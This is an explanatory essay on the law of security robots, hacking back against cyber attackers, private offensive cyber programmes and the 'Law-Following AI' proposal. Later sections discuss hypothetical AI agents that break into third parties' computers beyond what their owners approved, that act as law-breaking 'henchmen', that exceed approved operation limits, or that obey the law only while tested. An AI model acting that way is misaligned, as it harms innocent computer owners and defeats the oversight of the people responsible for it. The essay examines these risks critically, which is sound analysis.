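The American company Knightscope makes patrol robots called the K1, K5 and K7. It says that in its service a machine detects something, a person makes a decision, and a physical response on the ground follows. Bigda noted in *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards* that around 2017 the company's robots could only observe, report and speak to people. Bigda thought that, without new legislation, a person would still have to authorise any force.

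When a drunk man knocked over a K5 security robot near Knightscope's headquarters, the robot's siren went off and the company's vice president of marketing ran out and caught him, according to Reason (2017). If the executive had caught the wrong man, he would have had to justify the detention under the ordinary rules on citizen's arrest, just as he would have if a colleague's shout had alerted him.

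Robots can also hurt people by accident. Bigda described a 300-pound Knightscope robot that knocked down a toddler in a Californian shopping centre and did not stop. The child had cuts and bruises, and the company temporarily withdrew its robots. Bigda blamed the manufacturer because the robot's sensors should have prevented the collision, but found it harder to say who would be liable if a robot worked properly and used too much force. A robot is not an employee and cannot commit a tort, so vicarious liability would not help the injured person. That person would probably have to prove a defect in the machine or carelessness by its maker, its operator or the client.

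In an article on private security robots and deadly force, Elizabeth Joh asked whether self-defence law fits a machine with no life of its own to protect. Her *Policing Police Robots* (2016) deals with a similar problem for the police. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Joh told a reporter that the law on police force assumes "human decision-making about immediate human threats" (Stanford CIS, *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*). An officer who is far from the gunman is not protecting himself in the usual sense.

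The problem is manageable if a person controls the robot. Bigda compared the Dallas robot to a handgun in an officer's hand, and a guard steering an armed robot from a control room would likewise be the one using force. If someone attacked his client, he could rely on the rules about defending other people. But he would find it harder to show that he had to kill anyone, because he could often put the robot in the attacker's way and would be in no danger himself. Prosecutors declined to charge Michael Anthony over Banko Brown's death largely because he said he feared being stabbed, a fear that a remote guard would not have. Someone who attacks only the robot is damaging property, which rarely justifies deadly force.

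A robot that fires without an operator is harder to fit into these rules, which depend on what the defendant believed at the time, because the client may have been asleep when it fired. Section 9.44 of the Texas Penal Code already covers devices that protect property. It justifies using one only if the device is not meant to cause death or serious injury and the owner knows of no substantial risk that it will. Its use must also be reasonable given what the owner believed when he installed it. An owner therefore may not leave a machine to shoot a thief at night, even when Texas law would let him shoot the thief himself.

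Requiring a person to approve each use of force would keep someone responsible. But Joh warned that approval may mean little if the operator cannot tell how the software reached its decision. Someone overseeing dozens of robots may, at most, have time to veto a decision.

### Defending a client's network

"Hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's computers in response to an attack, is the closest software equivalent to chasing a thief. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally damage one by sending it code, even if the person doing so is a victim with good motives.

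*Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a firm may generally act within its own network but takes a legal risk when it acts outside it. The firm may lure an attacker to a fake website and record whatever he sends, but it cannot safely plant a program on his computer that reports back. A "canary token", a digital tripwire hidden in a file, is lawful while the file stays on the firm's network, but the firm may be breaking the Act if the token keeps reporting after a thief has copied the file to his own machine.

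A guard who leaves the client's property keeps any power of citizen's arrest that local law gives him, and in some places he may chase a thief and take the goods back. The Act gives no equivalent powers to someone defending a client's network.

Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio finds its stolen drawings on a university's server. The thieves broke into the server and are using it without the university's knowledge, as skilled attackers often do. If the firm's security team works out the password and logs in, it enters the university's computer without permission, and the firm's ownership of the drawings doesn't change that. If the team also deletes files, it may commit the separate offence of causing damage. The university and others who share the server could sue for any loss.

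Breaking in to delete the drawings would also achieve less than a jeweller does by taking back a stolen necklace, because the firm cannot know how many copies exist elsewhere. The firm would do better to contact the university, which can remove the files or let the team in. The firm can also go to the FBI or a judge. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an emergency court order to disable the internet addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a criminal network. Court orders take time, but a judge examines the claim before anyone disables a machine.

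An AI agent could break the Act without anyone at the firm deciding to. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an agent that continuously scans a client's network and takes defensive steps its owners have approved in advance. An attacker has taken over a machine on that network and is also using a third party's computers. If the agent follows the attacker onto those computers and takes the same steps there, the client, its software developer and its network operator may be liable for unauthorised access.

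### Privateers

The strongest case for loosening the law is that of a victim who knows how to stop an attack but is not legally allowed to. Raghavan and colleagues describe an email company whose staff have found a ransomware gang's servers and a flaw in the gang's tools that they could use to send victims the keys to unlock their files. The employees could go to prison for using the flaw.

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have given hacking victims a defence to prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify him or disrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first. An American whose computer they entered could still have sued them.

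Later bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a government's enemies. Representative David Schweikert introduced one in August 2025 aimed at foreign scam operations. Uren predicted in *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (2025) that it would not pass as written, but liked the idea of allowing private hacking in some circumstances. Congress had not acted on it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a broader bill. Lee said he wanted "American digital privateers" to raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026).

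The most serious objection is that defenders may misidentify the attacker. A store detective usually sees the person who took the goods, while a network defender sees the computer an attack came from, which may belong to another victim, such as the university in the example. Shutting that computer down could cut off everyone who depends on it and leave the attacker free to use a different one. Bloomberg Government also reported concerns that private hackers would disrupt police investigations.

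Retaliation is another danger. When American officials disrupted a hacking operation known as Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with junk traffic. They stopped only when they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a private company would not have that protection. Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) summarises an essay in which Ron Deibert warned that using private firms would complicate oversight and empower a corrupt industry.

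### Hacking under government orders

President Trump took a more cautious approach than the one in the privateer bills. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum he signed on 12 August, allows vetted American companies to spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf. Officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments run the programme and must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit a computer in the United States by mistake must stop and report it. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

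The engineering firm in Ohio still may not log in to the university's server, but it may pass what it knows to a participating company, which can then propose an operation. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) consider this arrangement closer to defence contracting than to hacking back by victims. A company that acts only on the government's behalf and under its supervision would also have trouble denying that its conduct was state action.

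The programme relies on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the lawfully authorised activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for such an agency. A presidential memorandum also cannot change another country's criminal law, so a company that breaks into a server in Germany on American orders could still be prosecuted there. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) says the memorandum leaves this risk unresolved. If the company goes beyond its orders, *Hencely* makes it hard for the company to claim the government's protection from a lawsuit.

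The memorandum reduces the risk of mistaken attribution by putting an official between the company and its target. But it also tells officials to assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. Foreign governments often hide behind criminal groups, and clear proof is hard to get. An American company could therefore attack another state's hackers while everyone involved treated them as ordinary criminals, and an operation against fraud might escalate as a result.

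Officials had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was moving to appoint the programme's leaders but had not decided how to pay companies or protect them from liability.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A ban on hacking back works partly because employees do not want to go to prison for their employer. An AI agent can take the same actions without that risk. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They define an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They argue that in high-stakes settings the law should require such agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional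 law, even when the people or organizations they work for order otherwise.

They call agents without that limit "AI henchmen". On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe described henchmen as "perfectly loyal" and willing to break the law for a principal. If the Ohio firm told a henchman to get its drawings back, the agent would log in to the university's server. A law-following agent would refuse to do that, but it could draft a letter to the university or prepare evidence for the FBI.

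O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and they fear that a state staffed by AI henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. Suing afterwards is a weak safeguard because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. The argument is weaker for private clients, because strangers can usually sue them, but it gains force when a client is hard to sue. Victims of Blackwater and CACI faced that difficulty in suing the contractors themselves.

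An early objection, made by a reader in the comments on O'Keefe's *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, was that requiring AI to follow the law adds little, because an AI that followed human preferences would obey any law that was obviously a good idea. O'Keefe replied that he meant a defined set of laws, not every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. His reply is convincing for agents that protect a client, because such an agent follows its client's preferences, not those of others such as the university, which would like its server left alone.

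The complaint that law is often unclear is harder to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current systems can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each rule into code, and that an agent could consult a lawyer in a hard case. That helps with logging in to the university's server, which is plainly unlawful, but it helps less with a canary token that may no longer be lawful once a thief has moved the file, or with an operation under the August memorandum whose legality no court has tested. An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would protect its client badly, while one that accepted any plausible reading of the law could justify a wide range of acts. Limiting the duty to clear violations of serious laws would avoid most of these problems but would allow some unlawful acts.

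*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether developers can make obedience to law last, since an agent might comply during testing and behave differently afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying, before agents are given government power, that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. That is a sensible condition for deployment, but it does not answer the objection, because an agent that behaves well only under test would pass.

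O'Keefe and colleagues compare their proposal to give software legal duties with the invention of corporate personhood, which also gave duties to something that was not human. The comparison is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, the law regulates corporations through the people who act for them. Prosecutors can charge an employee who hacks a server for a security company, but if a software agent does so on its own, they may find nobody who intended the crime.

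### How far software resembles a guard

Joh and Bigda compare robots directly with human officers and guards. O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI agents with human government employees, and writers on hacking back usually use privateers or defence contractors as their comparison. Applying the law of private guards to a program that defends a network is therefore mostly an inference from these works.

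Software that protects a client resembles a guard in the source of its authority, because neither can have a right that the client lacks. Both act for whoever pays for them, so strangers need protection from both.

A guard who breaks a thief's jaw can go to prison, and knowing this helps keep him within the law when he decides whether to obey an order. Software has no money to pay damages and no liberty to lose, so the law has to deter the people who build, sell and use it, who may be far from the decision. But a guard may also obey because he needs the job. Anthony went "hands-on" with Brown partly because he thought he would be fired if he refused. A developer can build a software agent that loses nothing by refusing.

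A guard can also be in only one place at a time, and if he misjudges a customer, he wrongs only that customer. But the same program may protect thousands of networks, and a flaw could lead it to attack innocent people's computers on many of them before anyone noticed. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack the White House Greenlights Private Sector Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that AI agents could exceed the approved limits of an operation faster than people can supervise them.

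A guard who catches a thief holds him for the police, and a court decides what happens next. Someone who uses a program to disable a server in another country has no suspect to hand over, and often no local officer is willing to take the case. The August memorandum addresses this by involving an official before the operation instead of after it. A company that hacks back on its own would have to decide who attacked it, choose the response and carry it out, without police to take over.
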